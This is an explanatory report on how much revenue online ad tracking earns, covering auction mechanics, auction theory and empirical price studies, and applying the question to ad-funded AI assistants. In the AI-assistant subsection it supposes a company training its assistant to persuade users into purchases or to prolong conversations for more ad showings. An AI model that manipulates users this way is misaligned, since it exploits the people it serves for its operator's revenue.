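# How much revenue user tracking earns, and how strongly it pulls AI assistants toward data collection and persuasion

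## How ads are sold, and what it means to say that tracking pays

Online advertising pays for much of the text, video and search that people get for free. Publishers, the companies that run sites and apps, sell screen space to advertisers, and the price depends partly on what the advertiser knows about the person who will see the ad. Tracking means recording what people do, often across many sites and apps, so that advertisers can use the record. Published estimates of how much more an ad earns with tracking run from about 4% to well over 100%. The size of this increase now matters for AI assistants too, because some of them, including ChatGPT, carry ads, and the companies that run them must decide how much to record about their users.

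*Economic Rationales for Regulating Behavioral Ads* (Moradi, Cheyre and Acquisti, 2026) traces digital advertising from what was probably the first banner ad, for AT&T in 1994, to a US market worth an estimated $257.7 billion in 2023. Digital ads bring in about two thirds of all US advertising revenue, more than television, radio, print and billboards combined.

Advertisers divide their spending between two ways of choosing which ad to show. In contextual advertising, the seller matches the ad to what is on the screen now, such as a page, a search query, or the current conversation. For example, an ad for running shoes might appear beside an article about marathons. In behavioral advertising, the seller uses a record of what the person did before, often on other sites and apps. Someone who looked at shoes yesterday can then see the same shoe ad beside a recipe.

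### From page load to payment

Suppose someone opens that marathon article on a newspaper's site. Code in the page contacts a supply-side platform, the software through which publishers sell their ad space. The platform offers the space on an ad exchange, which passes the offer to many demand-side platforms, the software through which advertisers buy. Amazon Ads, which sells such services, describes this process as a real-time auction in which the highest bidder's ad appears on the page. All of this happens after the reader clicks the link and before the page appears.

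The offer includes data about the page and the reader. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, describes a large media company's sales records in which each entry held the reader's IP address (the number that identifies an internet connection), the page's address, the ad's format, the price, and whether cookie information was available. A third-party cookie is a small file that lets a company other than the visited site recognize the same browser across many sites. A bidder can use the cookie to look up what that browser did last week, and still has the page and a rough location if the cookie is missing.

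The lookup can change the price because some readers are more likely to buy than others. Suppose a shoe shop makes $40 on each pair, and one in 20,000 readers of running articles buys a pair because of the ad. Showing the ad once is then worth a fifth of a cent to the shop, or $2 per thousand showings. (The industry quotes prices per thousand and calls this the CPM.) Among readers who looked at those shoes yesterday, the rate might be one in 4,000, which would make the same space worth $10 per thousand. For a reader who bought a pair last week, it is worth close to nothing. So tracking raises some bids and lowers others, and whether the newspaper gains depends on the average.

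After the auction, intermediaries take part of the advertiser's payment before the rest reaches the seller. The Association of National Advertisers (ANA), an American trade body, publishes quarterly figures from the sales logs of large advertisers. ANA's *Programmatic Transparency Benchmark* (2026) breaks down spending in the first quarter of the year. Among the half of advertisers who bought most efficiently, the buying platform took 6.6% of each dollar, data 3.4%, other buying-side costs 4.3% and the selling platform 12.8%, which left the seller 72.9%. Among the less efficient half, the seller got 70.5%. Fiducia's *ANA Programmatic Transparency Benchmark* (2026), a release from the technology firm that helps produce the figures, gives the latest total for these costs as 27.2% of spending in the second quarter.

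Some estimates of the publisher's share are much lower. *The Guardian* found that it received 30 pence of each pound that advertisers spent on its automated ads, as Moradi and colleagues recount. According to EFF, the paper's staff tested this in 2016 by buying ads on their own site, and 30% was the worst result. An earlier ANA study reported that only 36 cents of each dollar reach the consumer, but fees explain 29 of the missing cents. The other 35 went on ads that nobody could see, ads whose visibility nobody could measure, or ads on junk pages built to hold them, whose owners were still paid. A share of roughly 70% is the better current figure for large advertisers. It is still somewhat high, because the ANA leaves out agency and ad-serving fees, and because over 40% of the spending it tracks goes to internet-connected television rather than web pages or apps.

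### What the record is for

Advertisers use tracking data to measure the effect of ads as well as to choose who sees them. The shoe shop can put code on its checkout page that recognizes the same browser, and so count how many people saw the ad and later bought. Advertisers call the purchase, or any other action they want people to take, a conversion. This count can overstate the ad's effect because it credits the ad with every buyer who saw it, and people who looked at shoes yesterday were already more likely to buy. The shop ought to pay for the incremental effect, meaning the conversions that would not have happened without the ad. To measure that, it needs a comparison group that did not see the ad.

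The record also lets advertisers limit how often one person sees the same ad. Google lists these limits, called frequency caps, among the tools for buyers on its exchange. Without a cookie or some substitute, a returning reader looks like a new one at every visit, and the shop may pay to show them the same ad a thirtieth time with no effect.

When a browser blocks third-party cookies, it disrupts all of these uses at once. If ads to that browser then sell for less, the cause may be poorer matching, advertisers avoiding what they cannot measure, wasted repeats, or a mix of these, and the price alone is not enough to tell how much each contributes. An ad can also involve tracking without behavioral targeting, since the shop can buy space purely by topic and still track which viewers go on to buy. A comparison of contextual with behavioral ads can therefore give a different answer from a comparison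 of ads with and without cookies, even when both are sound.

### The premium and the loss

Studies also report their results on different bases, and this creates disagreement where there may be none. Let *a* be the average price of an ad with tracking and *b* the average price without it. The tracking premium measures the gap against the lower price:

P = a/b − 1

The revenue loss measures the same gap against the higher price:

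L = 1 − b/a

Since a/b equals 1 + P, b/a equals 1/(1 + P), and so

L = P/(1 + P), or, the other way round, P = L/(1 − L).

If publishers lose 52% of revenue without tracking, an ad that sells for $1.00 with tracking sells for 48 cents without it. The extra 52 cents is a premium of 108% over the untracked price. If tracking adds 4%, an ad that sells for $1.00 without tracking sells for $1.04 with it, and removing tracking loses 4 cents out of 104, or 3.8%. Both the 52% loss and the 4% gain come from real estimates. Expressed as premiums, they are 108% and 4%, a wider gap than between 52% and 4%.

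| Price without tracking | Price with tracking | Tracking premium | Revenue loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.00 | $1.04 | 4% | 3.8% |
| $1.00 | $1.25 | 25% | 20% |
| $1.00 | $2.00 | 100% | 50% |
| $1.00 | $2.08 | 108% | 52% |
| $1.00 | $6.00 | 500% | 83% |

The choice of base hardly matters when the gap is small, but it matters a great deal when the gap is large, because the loss can't exceed 100% while the premium has no upper limit. Lobbyists who want tracking to look indispensable will therefore do better to quote the premium.

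### Whose money

Even on a common base, studies may measure different parties' gains. Most estimate what a publisher receives per ad. The effect on the publisher's total ad revenue is smaller, because some readers never had a usable cookie. If a share *s* of a site's ads carry tracking and earn a premium *P* over the rest, a ban on tracking would cost the site *sP*/(1 + *sP*) of its ad revenue, assuming the price of untracked ads doesn't change. With a premium of 108% and tracking on half the ads, the site would lose 35% of its ad revenue, compared with 52% if every ad were tracked.

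Tracking should usually raise what advertisers pay and what publishers receive by the same percentage, provided intermediaries take the same percentage of every sale. EFF reports that advertisers pay up to 500% more for targeted ads while publishers receive only 4% more, and concludes that intermediaries keep the difference. More likely, the two figures describe different ads and different buyers, and the 500% is a maximum. If both figures applied to the same sale, an advertiser would pay $6.00 for a tracked ad instead of $1.00 for a contextual one, the publisher would receive at most $1.04, and intermediaries would keep at least 83% of the $6.00. That share is hard to believe, since it is about three times the fees in the ANA's logs and higher than in *The Guardian*'s worst case.

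A platform's total earnings are even harder to interpret. Google and Facebook sell ads on their own services, where they hold first-party data, which is what a service records about how people use it. Google also earns fees as an intermediary in ad sales between other companies, and in April 2025 the US Justice Department won an antitrust case over Google's dominance of that business. A platform can therefore earn a lot from data while publishers benefit little. Its earnings can also be high for reasons that have little to do with data, such as more users, more ads per page, or a lack of rivals.

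The advertiser's gain is the profit on sales the ads caused, minus the cost of the ads. This gain can be large even when the publisher's premium is small, if few bidders compete for a particular reader and the winner gets the space cheaply. It can also be negative, if the advertiser credits the ads with sales that would have happened anyway.

The last quantity is what the whole market would lose if nobody could track. Suppose half of all browsers carry cookies, and ads sell for $2 on those and $1 on the rest. The measured loss is 50%, but part of that gap exists because advertisers can move their money to the trackable half. If cookies vanished everywhere and advertisers spent as much on web ads as before, the average price would stay at $1.50 and publishers as a group would lose nothing. If advertisers instead moved the money to television or didn't spend it, the loss could be as bad as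 the comparison suggests, or worse. Moradi and colleagues complain that research has focused on narrow, short-term effects of this kind and has found little about how the gains are divided among everyone involved. They favor regulation, and one of them, Acquisti, also co-authored the 4% estimate, but this criticism applies to low estimates as much as to high ones.

### Is surveillance the source of the profits?

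The best-known argument that tracking pays comes from Shoshana Zuboff, a business professor whose 2019 book made "surveillance capitalism" a common phrase. Her paper *Surveillance Capitalism and the Challenge of Collective Action* starts with Google's early search logs, which the company at first used only to improve search. After the dot-com crash, under pressure from investors, Google began using them to match ads to users' interests. Zuboff calls data beyond what a service needs to improve itself "behavioral surplus", and argues that it turned Google into a business, with revenue rising from $86 million in 2001 to $3.2 billion in 2004. On her account, better predictions need more data, so companies must keep extending what they collect.

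The growth is real, but the figures cover the whole platform, so they don't show how much came from personal records. Google was also gaining users and developing its ad auctions. Zuboff reports that Eric Schmidt, its former chief executive, credited the auctions with revealing what business the company was in. Much of the matching she describes paired ads with search keywords. Such ads are contextual, even if Google learned which pairings work from the clicks of millions of earlier users. Zuboff's surplus includes those pooled logs as well as individual profiles, so her thesis could be right about data in general even if the tracking premium is small.

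Tim Hwang, who once led Google's public policy work on AI, doubts that online ads work well. In the recorded talk *Adtech and the Attention Economy* (Hwang and Weigel, 2020), he discusses his book *Subprime Attention Crisis*, which likens the ad market to the mortgage bubble before 2008. Procter & Gamble cut about $200 million from its digital advertising and reported no noticeable change in what consumers did. A Google report found that close to 60% of ads never had a chance to be seen. Hwang adds that ads can be just as effective with the data removed. Procter & Gamble's cut had no comparison group, however, and the company cut ads, not tracking. The result is evidence about whether the company had been wasting money, which it could have been whatever premium tracking earns. Visibility also looks better now, at least for large advertisers. Fiducia estimates that about 10% of spending goes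 to ads that are out of view, though a further share goes to ads that nobody can measure.

In *How to destroy surveillance capitalism*, the novelist and activist Cory Doctorow accepts that the surveillance is dangerous but rejects Zuboff's account of its power. He objects that critics who distrust everything else the technology companies claim take their sales pitches at face value. Heavy spending by advertisers could reflect monopoly or a shared delusion. Doctorow argues that targeting mostly finds people who already want a product, such as a refrigerator. It does this better than older kinds of advertising, but that is far from controlling minds. Even when targeting triples the rate at which people buy something, he notes, the rate began far below 1% and is still below 1%.

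That last point is right about persuasion but misleading about money. If targeting raises the number of people who buy after seeing an ad from one in 1,000 to three, 997 still don't buy. But if the ad caused those purchases, the space is worth three times as much to the advertiser, a premium of 200%. There can therefore be a strong motive to collect data even when ads have little influence on any one person.

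### The same question for AI assistants

Zuboff's article already described Amazon's Alexa and Google's Home as supply chains for behavioral data. The assistants of 2026 hold far longer conversations, and the companies that run them face the same economic question that websites did, which is how much a record of the user's past adds to the price of an ad. The more it adds, the more reason a company has to keep that record and to buy or borrow off-site data, such as advertisers' purchase records. A promise not to keep the record also costs the company more.

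Hwang grants the industry only one claim, that search ads tend to work better than other ads because people see them just after expressing a want. Someone who asks an assistant which shoes suit flat feet has expressed a want in some detail, and an ad can be chosen from that question without any history. The relevant comparison for an assistant is therefore between ads chosen from the current conversation alone and ads chosen from the conversation plus a record of the user's past activity. Most studies of websites instead compare ads based on such a record with ads based, at best, on the topic of the page.

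An assistant company could also raise its ad revenue without learning more about its users. It could train the assistant to talk people into purchases, which would make each ad more valuable, or to keep them chatting, which would let it show more ads at the same price. A high tracking premium would not be evidence that either method raises revenue.

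## What economic theory predicts about the value of targeting

In the shoe shop example, tracking raised the shop's bid for some readers and lowered it for others. The newspaper's gain depends on the other bidders as well as the average of those bids, because the price in an auction depends on how much the runner-up will pay. Tracking can raise the winner's bid while leading everyone else to drop out.

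### An auction with two kinds of reader

In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Each bidder's best strategy is to bid exactly what the ad is worth to it, because its bid affects whether it wins but not what it pays. For example, a site's readers might be half runners and half gardeners. A shoe shop values a thousand ads shown to runners at $10 and a thousand shown to gardeners at $2. A seed company values the same ads at $2 and $10, respectively.

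With tracking, the shop bids $10 for runners and the seed company bids $2, so the shop wins and pays $2. For gardeners, the bids are reversed, and the seed company wins and pays $2. Without tracking, neither advertiser knows who is reading, so each bids the average of $10 and $2, and the price is $6. Tracking therefore matches every ad to the right reader but reduces the site's revenue by two thirds.

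If a second shoe shop and a second seed company join the bidding, two bidders value each runner at $10, so the price with tracking is $10. Without tracking, all four bid $6, so tracking now raises revenue by 67%.

| Advertisers | Price with tracking | Price without | Effect of tracking |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shoe shop, one seed company | $2 | $6 | −67% |
| Two shoe shops, one seed company | $10 for runners, $2 for gardeners (average $6) | $6 | none |
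| Two shoe shops, two seed companies | $10 | $6 | +67% |

The first row is an example of a general result. If there are only two bidders and no minimum price, telling them both more about the reader never raises the average price. The price is the lower of the two bids, and the average of the lower of two numbers can't be more than the lower of their averages. With three or more bidders, telling them more may raise the average price.

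A minimum price changes the answer again. If the site in the first row knows who the runners are and what the shop will pay, it can charge just under $10 and keep nearly all the value of the match. Even a crude minimum of $7 reverses the result, because tracked ads then sell for $7 and untracked ads, which draw bids of only $6, don't sell.

### Thin markets

Levin and Milgrom (2009), in *Online Advertising*, argued that fine targeting creates thin markets, meaning markets with few bidders, and that sellers often do better with conflation, or treating similar things as identical. For example, wheat buyers once sampled each farmer's grain, but standard grades later let railroads pool the grain and buyers bid for all of it at once. Selling N identical items together at a near-competitive price takes N + 1 serious bids, while selling them in N separate auctions takes 2N, and those bids must happen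 to fall two to each auction.

Levin and Milgrom's best example comes from Facebook, which suggested a price of 3 to 13 cents a click for reaching Harvard economics majors but 54 to 71 cents for Harvard graduates in general. These prices come from one magazine article, so they illustrate the problem without showing how common it is. Levin and Milgrom also said they would not be surprised if the trend toward finer targeting weakened, but it did not. Moradi and colleagues report that auctions for single ad showings now handle the vast majority of online ad sales. Automated bidding has probably made competing for narrow groups cheap enough that a shortage of bidders is a smaller problem than it looked in 2009.

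*Targeting in Advertising Markets* (Bergemann and Bonatti, 2010) finds the same effect when ordinary supply and demand set the price of ads, so it does not depend on the second-price rule. In the model, each person wants one product, and an ad makes a sale only if it reaches someone who wants that product. Targeting improves as people who want the same product gather in the same outlets. At one extreme, everybody reads a single national newspaper, and at the other, each product has its own outlet, such as a cycling magazine for racing bikes. As targeting improves, sales keep rising, but the price of ads first rises and then falls. Each ad becomes more productive, which raises the price, but each advertiser also withdraws to the few outlets where its customers are, and eventually the loss of competition lowers the price by more than the added productivity raises it. Bergemann and Bonatti also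 describe a model by Susan Athey and Joshua Gans in which targeting is worth more when ad space is scarce, because a publisher with unlimited space could earn as much by showing more untargeted ads.

Data can also lower bids when only some advertisers have it. Arnosti, Beck and Milgrom (2016) explain why in *Adverse Selection and Auction Design for Internet Display Advertising*. A car maker running a general brand campaign can't measure what each viewer is worth, while a retailer that counts sales can. If the same viewers are valuable to both, the retailer outbids the car maker for them and leaves it the rest. The car maker then has reason to bid less for every viewer.

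A seller that controls the data can avoid some of this loss by releasing only part of the data. *Optimal Information Disclosure in Classic Auctions* (Bergemann, Heumann and colleagues, 2022) finds that the seller earns most by letting bidders learn their exact value for an item when it is low, but only that it is high when it is high. A bidder with a very high value is likely to have no close rival, and pooling the high values makes the top bidders bid alike. A newspaper whose readers carry third-party cookies would gain little from withholding data this way, since bidders can look up the cookies themselves. A search engine or AI assistant company that sells ads using its own records can do it, so targeting should be less likely to lower its revenue.

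### Why the price gap is not the cost of a ban

Most of the evidence on tracking compares tracked ads with untracked ones in a market that has both. A ban can eliminate the price difference between them without reducing publishers' total revenue, provided advertisers spend as much as before. Suppose advertisers spend a fixed $100, half the ads are tracked, and a tracked ad costs twice as much as an untracked one. The tracked half earns $66.67 and the untracked half earns $33.33. After a ban, each half earns $50.

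More generally, if the budget is *B*, there are *N* ads, and a share *s* of them carry tracking, the untracked price *u* must satisfy 2*u* × *sN* + *u* × (1 − *s*)*N* = *B*, which gives

u = B / (N(1 + s))

When almost every ad carries tracking, an untracked ad earns about half of *B*/*N*. As tracking disappears, the price of an untracked ad rises to *B*/*N*, but the measured gap between tracked and untracked ads stays at 50% throughout. A small site that loses tracking alone loses half of what its tracked ads earned, because the money goes to its competitors. Multiplying that loss by the number of sites in the country therefore doesn't give the loss from ending tracking everywhere.

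At the opposite extreme, advertisers have no fixed budget and buy ads only while the ads pay for themselves. Banning tracked ads then doesn't change what an untracked ad is worth to them. After the ban both halves earn $33.33, and publishers lose a third of their revenue. The tracked half loses 50%, which matches the gap before the ban. Publishers could lose even more if advertisers had used tracked ads to learn which sites work, and stopped advertising on the web without them. Real advertisers are a mixture. A firm that sets its advertising budget once a year resembles the first case for a while, and a retailer that checks its return on each campaign resembles the second.

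Published totals often depend on an untested assumption that the second case holds. Miller and Skiera (2023), in *Economic Consequences of Online Tracking Restrictions*, followed the cookies of 54,127 users on a European ad exchange for about two and a half years. They calculated that limiting cookies to a one-year life would cut the total value of cookies by about 9%. They applied that percentage to Europe's €10.6 billion of cookie-based display revenue and estimated that €904 million a year was at risk. But the prices they used come from a market where advertisers could choose between old cookies and new ones. If the limit covered everyone, advertisers would probably spend part of that €904 million on younger cookies.

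### An estimate of a full ban

*The Impact of Privacy Policy on the Auction Market for Online Display* (Johnson, 2013) studies a general ban on tracking by inferring from past bids what each advertiser would do without it, then simulating the auctions. It uses one week of ad exchange data from 2010, and its estimates cover more than 100 million auctions for American users on the three highest-earning publishers.

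The data included the top two bids in each auction but not what the bidders knew about the user, which Johnson inferred from the pattern of bids. If an advertiser's bids vary more between users than between visits by the same user, the advertiser must be responding to something about the user. The simulated ban removes that part of the variation. For example, if half the audience is men, an advertiser that used to bid $1 for men only would bid 50 cents for everyone under the ban.

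In the simulation, a full ban cut publishers' revenue by 38.5%, equivalent to a tracking premium of 63%. It cut advertisers' surplus, meaning what the ads were worth to them minus what they paid, by 45.5%. Individual publishers lost between 12.1% and 48.5% of their revenue. Johnson also estimated a revenue loss of 34.6% if users had to opt in to tracking and 3.9% if they had to opt out to avoid it. But these estimates are just the full-ban loss multiplied by 90% and 10%, the shares of users assumed to go untracked, and they assume that prices for the remaining users would not change.

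In Johnson's simulation, a ban causes many bidders to drop out, whereas the worked auction suggests that it might have helped publishers by bringing bidders together. The bidders drop out because publishers had set high minimum prices, and many bids fall below the minimum once advertisers bid for the average user. Only a fifth of the ad spaces in the data found a buyer, and only a tenth attracted two or more bids.

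That makes the 38.5% depend heavily on publishers keeping those minimums after the ban, as Johnson assumed they would. Johnson gives the example of an advertiser that values its target audience at $1 and finds it among 40% of one site's users and 60% of another's. Without tracking, it bids 40 and 60 cents, and if both sites demand at least 50 cents, it abandons the first. In practice, the first site might lower its minimum, or the advertiser might spend more on the second. Johnson lists both as extensions that would reduce the loss. Smith (2016), an economist at the US Federal Trade Commission, adds in a response titled *Discussion* that the data cannot show what advertisers would pay for people they chose not to target. The true figure could be anything from zero to the minimum price, and Johnson used zero.

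These assumptions all push the estimate up. The biddings in the data push it down, because bidders that judged each user in real time, and could use the most detailed records, won only about 10% of the sales, and their share of the market soon grew several times over. Even so, 38.5% is best read as the loss if everyone kept behaving as before. In slides from 2016, Johnson still marked the results as preliminary and asked readers not to cite them for policy purposes.

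### Who keeps the gain

In the auction with runners and gardeners, tracking always raises the value of the ads from $6 to $10, because each reader sees the ad that suits them. With one advertiser of each kind, the advertisers gain $8 and the site loses $4. With two of each kind, the site gets the entire extra $4 because of competition between the advertisers.

The owner of the data can also take part of the value of a better match. *Selling Cookies* (Bergemann and Bonatti, 2015) models a company that alone holds a large database and charges advertisers for each query about a person. A platform that has both the data and the audience is in a stronger position. In the model in *How Do Digital Advertising Auctions Impact Product Prices?* (Bergemann, Bonatti and Wu, 2024), such a platform earns most by running the advertisers' campaigns for them, forming the matches and setting the prices itself,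 instead of holding an auction.

Moradi and colleagues compare two accounts of this market. In one, intermediaries help buyers and sellers find each other and everybody gains. In the other, a few intermediaries use the data to take most of the gain from advertisers and publishers who have many competitors. Their example is a maker of golf equipment that used to advertise in golf magazines. Tracking lets it find the same golfers on YouTube or a news site, so the magazines no longer control access to them. But the golf company now bids against firms selling sports cars, Italian shoes and cooking classes to the same people.

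This complicates the thin-market argument, because a person with a detailed profile can attract bidders from many industries even if a narrow category attracts few. The price of that person's attention may rise while the magazine's revenue falls. Advertisers may not gain either, if each buys targeted ads mainly to stop rivals from taking its customers. They might then all be better off if none bought targeted ads, but a firm that stopped alone would risk losing customers. Moradi and colleagues concede that there is little empirical work on whether behavioral ads have this effect.

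The models disagree about whether targeting helps or harms consumers. Better-matched ads save people time searching. But de Cornière and de Nijs (2016), in *Online advertising and privacy*, show that product prices rise when a platform reveals information about consumers to bidders, even if each firm charges everyone the same price. A firm that expects its ads to reach mainly people who like its product has less reason to keep the price low. The effect on consumers also depends on what the data reveals. In an example from the economist Hal Varian, which Moradi and colleagues recount, consumers gain if telemarketers learn what they like but lose if telemarketers learn the most they would pay.

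### What an experiment would have to vary

A publisher can measure its own premium by hiding the record for randomly chosen readers and comparing prices. To measure the effect of a general ban, an experimenter would have to vary the share of people who can be tracked, say 95% in some countries, 50% in others and 5% in the rest. The price of untracked ads should rise as tracking becomes rarer if budgets are fixed, as in the formula above, but should not change if advertisers pay only what an ad is worth to them.

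| Quantity | What to vary at random | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| One publisher's premium | Whether bidders can see a reader's record | Price per ad on the same site |
| Loss from a general ban | The share of people tracked in whole markets | Total revenue of all publishers, and spending on other media |
| Advertiser's gain | Whether the advertiser can use the record, and, within each group, whether people see its ads at all | Profit on the extra sales, minus the cost of the ads |
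| Share kept by intermediaries and platforms | Whether bidders can see the record | What the advertiser pays and what the publisher receives for the same ad |
| Consumer's gain | Tracking across whole product markets, so that firms have reason to change their prices | Prices, quality and time spent searching |

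## Comparisons of tracked and untracked ads in sales records

Few publishers randomly hide readers' tracking data, so most estimates of what tracking earns come from sales records. Publishers and ad exchanges log the price of each ad they sell and whether a cookie came with it, and researchers compare the prices of ads with and without cookies. But these ads also differ in devices, sites and buyers, so the estimate depends heavily on which of these differences the researchers adjust for.

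### Early price comparisons

In 2010 the economist Howard Beales, a former director of consumer protection at the US Federal Trade Commission, published a survey of 12 ad networks, companies that buy space from many publishers and resell it to advertisers. All 12 belonged to the Network Advertising Initiative, the industry coalition that sponsored the study. Together they took in $3.32 billion in 2009, about 40% of display advertising revenue, which includes banners and video but not search ads. Counting each network equally, they charged an average of 2.68 times as much for behavioral ads as for "run-of-network" ads, which a network may place on any of its sites. When Beales weighted the networks by their behavioral revenue, the average price per thousand impressions was $4.12 for behavioral ads and $1.98 for run-of-network ads, a ratio of about 2.1. Run-of-network ads therefore earned 63%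 less per impression than behavioral ads by the first average and 52% less by the second.

Neither figure compares behavioral ads with contextual ones. Beales asked for contextual prices but got too few usable answers to report them. The behavioral price covered data and analysis as well as ad space, and the survey can't show what the same space would have earned without the data.

Beales and Eisenach (2014) compared ads with and without cookies on two ad exchanges, adjusting for the user's device, browser and language and for the ad's size and position. Johnson's *Economics of Digital Ad Identity*, a set of slides reviewing these studies, lists their result as a loss of more than 66% and calls the study industry work that lacks attention to detail. In *Effect of disabling third-party cookies on publisher revenue*, the Google researchers Ravichandran and Korula (2019) report that users without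 cookies brought in 37.5% less than users with new cookies and up to 66% less than users with older ones.

Miller and Skiera followed the same cookies over time and found that only about 13% of them gained daily value as they aged. Those cookies were worth about four times the average. Comparing old cookies with new ones wouldn't have shown whether a longer record is itself worth more, because people who keep a cookie for a year may differ from people who delete it after a week.

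### How weighting makes the groups comparable

Inverse probability weighting is a common way to compare unlike groups. It gives some ads more weight than others so that the tracked and untracked groups have the same mix of devices, places and sites. In the invented example below, a site sells 800 ads on desktops and 200 on phones. Tracking adds 4% to the price on both, but cookies are available for 90% of the desktop ads and only half of the phone ads.

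| Group | Ads | Price per thousand | Chance of being in this group | Weight | Weighted number of ads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desktop, cookie | 720 | $1.30 | 90% | 1.11 | 800 |
| Desktop, no cookie | 80 | $1.25 | 10% | 10 | 800 |
| Phone, cookie | 100 | $0.52 | 50% | 2 | 200 |
| Phone, no cookie | 100 | $0.50 | 50% | 2 | 200 |

The raw averages are $1.20 with a cookie and $0.83 without, a premium of 45%. Most of this gap exists because more of the untracked ads are on phones, where every ad is cheap. To remove it, a researcher would:

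1. Estimate the probability *p* that each ad comes with a cookie, given the device and whatever else the records contain.
2. Weight each tracked ad by 1/*p* and each untracked ad by 1/(1 − *p*). An untracked desktop ad is rare, so it counts ten times.
3. Compare the weighted averages, which here are $1.144 and $1.10. The premium is now 4%, the true figure.

An "augmented" version adds a second model that uses the same records to predict each ad's price with and without a cookie. The estimate is then sound if either model is correct. But both models can fail if tracked and untracked ads differ in a way that affects the price and isn't recorded.

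### The 4% estimate, and why others call it 8%

Marotta, Abhishek and Acquisti (2019), in *Online Tracking and Publishers' Revenues*, applied the augmented method to about 2 million ads that a large media company sold in one week of May 2016. The company owned 60 sites, mostly lifestyle, fashion and news, and 91% of the ads came with a cookie. Ads with a cookie sold for an average of $1.18 per thousand, and ads without one sold for $0.74, or 37% less before adjustment. Marotta and colleagues reported that, after the adjustment, a cookie raised the publisher's revenue by only about 4%, or $0.00008 per ad.

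The $0.00008 and 4% figures come from different calculations. The paper's adjusted average prices are $1.02 per thousand ads with a cookie and $0.93 without. The difference of almost 9 cents per thousand gives the $0.00008 per ad, but it is a premium of 9% over the price without a cookie, or a loss of 8% from the price with one. The 4% comes from another version of the model, which uses the logarithm of the price.

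A model of logarithms in effect averages percentage changes, so it gives a cheap ad the same weight as an expensive one. For example, if a cookie adds nothing to the price of a 10-cent ad and 8% to the price of a $2.00 ad, the average increase is 4%, but total revenue rises by 7.6%. The two results are therefore compatible if cookies raise the prices of expensive ads by a larger percentage. Laub, Miller and Skiera (2024), in *The Economic Value of User-Tracking for Publishers*, cite the same study as finding an 8% loss, which they probably calculated from the dollar averages. Johnson's slides give 11%, which matches neither calculation.

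The 8% figure better summarizes what the publisher would lose because it is based on dollars rather than an average of percentages. Marotta and colleagues estimate that a site showing 4 million ads a day would lose about $320 a day without cookies. At $1.02 per thousand ads, that site earns $4,080 a day, so its loss would also be just under 8%.

### The 52% estimate

Johnson, Shriver and Du (2020), in *Consumer Privacy Choice in Online Advertising*, studied people who had refused behavioral ads. Since 2010, the American ad industry has let people opt out through AdChoices, a program they can reach by clicking a small icon on an ad. On the ad exchange that supplied the data, only 0.23% of American ad showings went to people who had opted out. Those ads brought in 52% less than comparable ads shown to other users, and the results for Europe and Canada were broadly similar. Johnson, Shriver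 and Du calculated that the industry lost about $8.58 in ad spending for each American who opted out.

According to Johnson's slides, "comparable" means that the ads had the same placement, day and hour, and that the users had the same browser and region and had browsed similar categories of sites. But Johnson, Shriver and Du found that people who seek out a privacy setting are more technically sophisticated than other users, and such people may also be less interested in ads. So few people opted out that an advertiser could ignore them and lose almost nothing, but ignoring them would be a poor strategy if half the audience had opted out.

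### Why the two estimates differ

Differences in the base used to calculate the percentages explain little of the gap between the estimates. INFORMS's *Researchers Find that Cookies Increase Ad Revenue for Online Publishers*, a release from the publisher of the 52% study, also describes that study's result as a doubling of the price. Expressed the same way, the lower estimate is an increase of 4% to 9%.

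Intermediaries' fees explain little of the disagreement either. Marotta and colleagues raised the possibility that advertisers pay a large premium for targeting and publishers receive only a small part of it. If so, the percentage lost without tracking should shrink between the advertiser and the publisher. But Johnson, Shriver and Du could follow the payment through each intermediary, and according to Johnson's slides, it was lower for untracked ads by roughly the same percentage at every step.

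**Who lacks a cookie.** In the media company's data, cookies were usually missing because of the browser's settings rather than a decision about ads. Safari accounted for 73% of the ads without a cookie and 38% of those with one. Users without cookies were probably much like everyone else, whereas the AdChoices users had deliberately opted out. The 52% could therefore be too high for ordinary users, though by how much is unclear.

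Laub and colleagues suggest that the media company could make up for missing third-party cookies with first-party data, by recognizing returning readers through a login or its own cookie. That seems unlikely in this case, because the field for audience data was empty whenever the cookie was missing. The company's subject matter is a better explanation. An advertiser can learn a good deal about the readers of a fashion magazine from the fact that they are reading it. In Laub and colleagues' data from 2016, sites with a narrow theme lost only 0.9% without tracking, while sites with broad content, such as general news, lost 26.6%. In the AdExchanger interview *Marketing Professor Garrett Johnson Wants You To Know That Cookies Increase Ad Revenue*, Johnson called the 4% "rather low" but said the company might be a premium publisher with better contextual options.

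**Ads that didn't sell.** Marotta and colleagues analyzed only completed sales in open auctions, in which any advertiser on the exchange may bid. Open auctions made up more than 90% of the company's sales, so leaving out private deals probably matters less than leaving out ads that didn't sell. Revenue per ad sold was about 95 cents higher for each extra dollar in the publisher's minimum price, which suggests that many ads sold at or near the minimum. If so, a cookie can affect whether an ad sells without much affecting its price. Suppose the minimum is $1.00 and 90% of tracked ads sell, at $1.04 on average, while only half of untracked ads sell, at $1.00. The sales records would show untracked ads selling for 4% less, but the publisher would earn 47% less per untracked ad offered.

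Marotta and colleagues compared ads bought by the same advertiser, but Johnson, Shriver and Du apparently did not. This difference may matter most. Suppose a car maker buys both tracked and untracked ads at $1 each, and a shoe shop buys only tracked ads, at $2 each. If each buys half the tracked ads, those ads average $1.50, and a publisher without tracking loses a third of its revenue. But a comparison within each advertiser finds no loss, because the car maker pays the same price for both kinds and the shop has no untracked ads to compare.

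Laub and colleagues' larger study shows how much this choice can matter. It covered 42 million ads that a European exchange sold for 111 publishers in two weeks of April 2016. The raw loss was about 60%. It fell to 53% when they accounted for the device, browser, time and location, and to 42% when they added the ad's position and format and the publisher. When they also accounted for the advertiser, it fell to 18%. They prefer the 18% estimate, and note that some advertisers may bid mainly on users they can track.

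For a publisher that loses tracking while its rivals keep it, 42% is probably closer to the real loss, because the departure of those advertisers is part of that loss. The 18% would be more relevant if the advertisers came back, as some might if they could not track users anywhere. The raw loss is too high in both cases, since ads on phones and in small formats would sell at low prices with or without tracking.

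| Study | Ads compared | Raw loss | Adjusted loss | Same advertiser? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beales | Behavioral and run-of-network, 2009 | 52% | none made | no |
| Beales and Eisenach | With and without cookies | not given | 37.5% to 66% | no |
| Johnson, Shriver and Du | Opted-out and other users | not given | 52% | no |
| Marotta and colleagues | With and without cookies, 2016 | 37% | 4% or 8% | yes |
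| Laub and colleagues, European web | With and without cookies, 2016 | 60% | 42% | no |
| Laub and colleagues, European web | With and without cookies, 2016 | 60% | 18% | yes |
| Laub and colleagues, European apps | With and without device ID, 2023 | 25% | 23% | no |
| Laub and colleagues, American apps | With and without device ID, 2023 | 45% | 47% | no |

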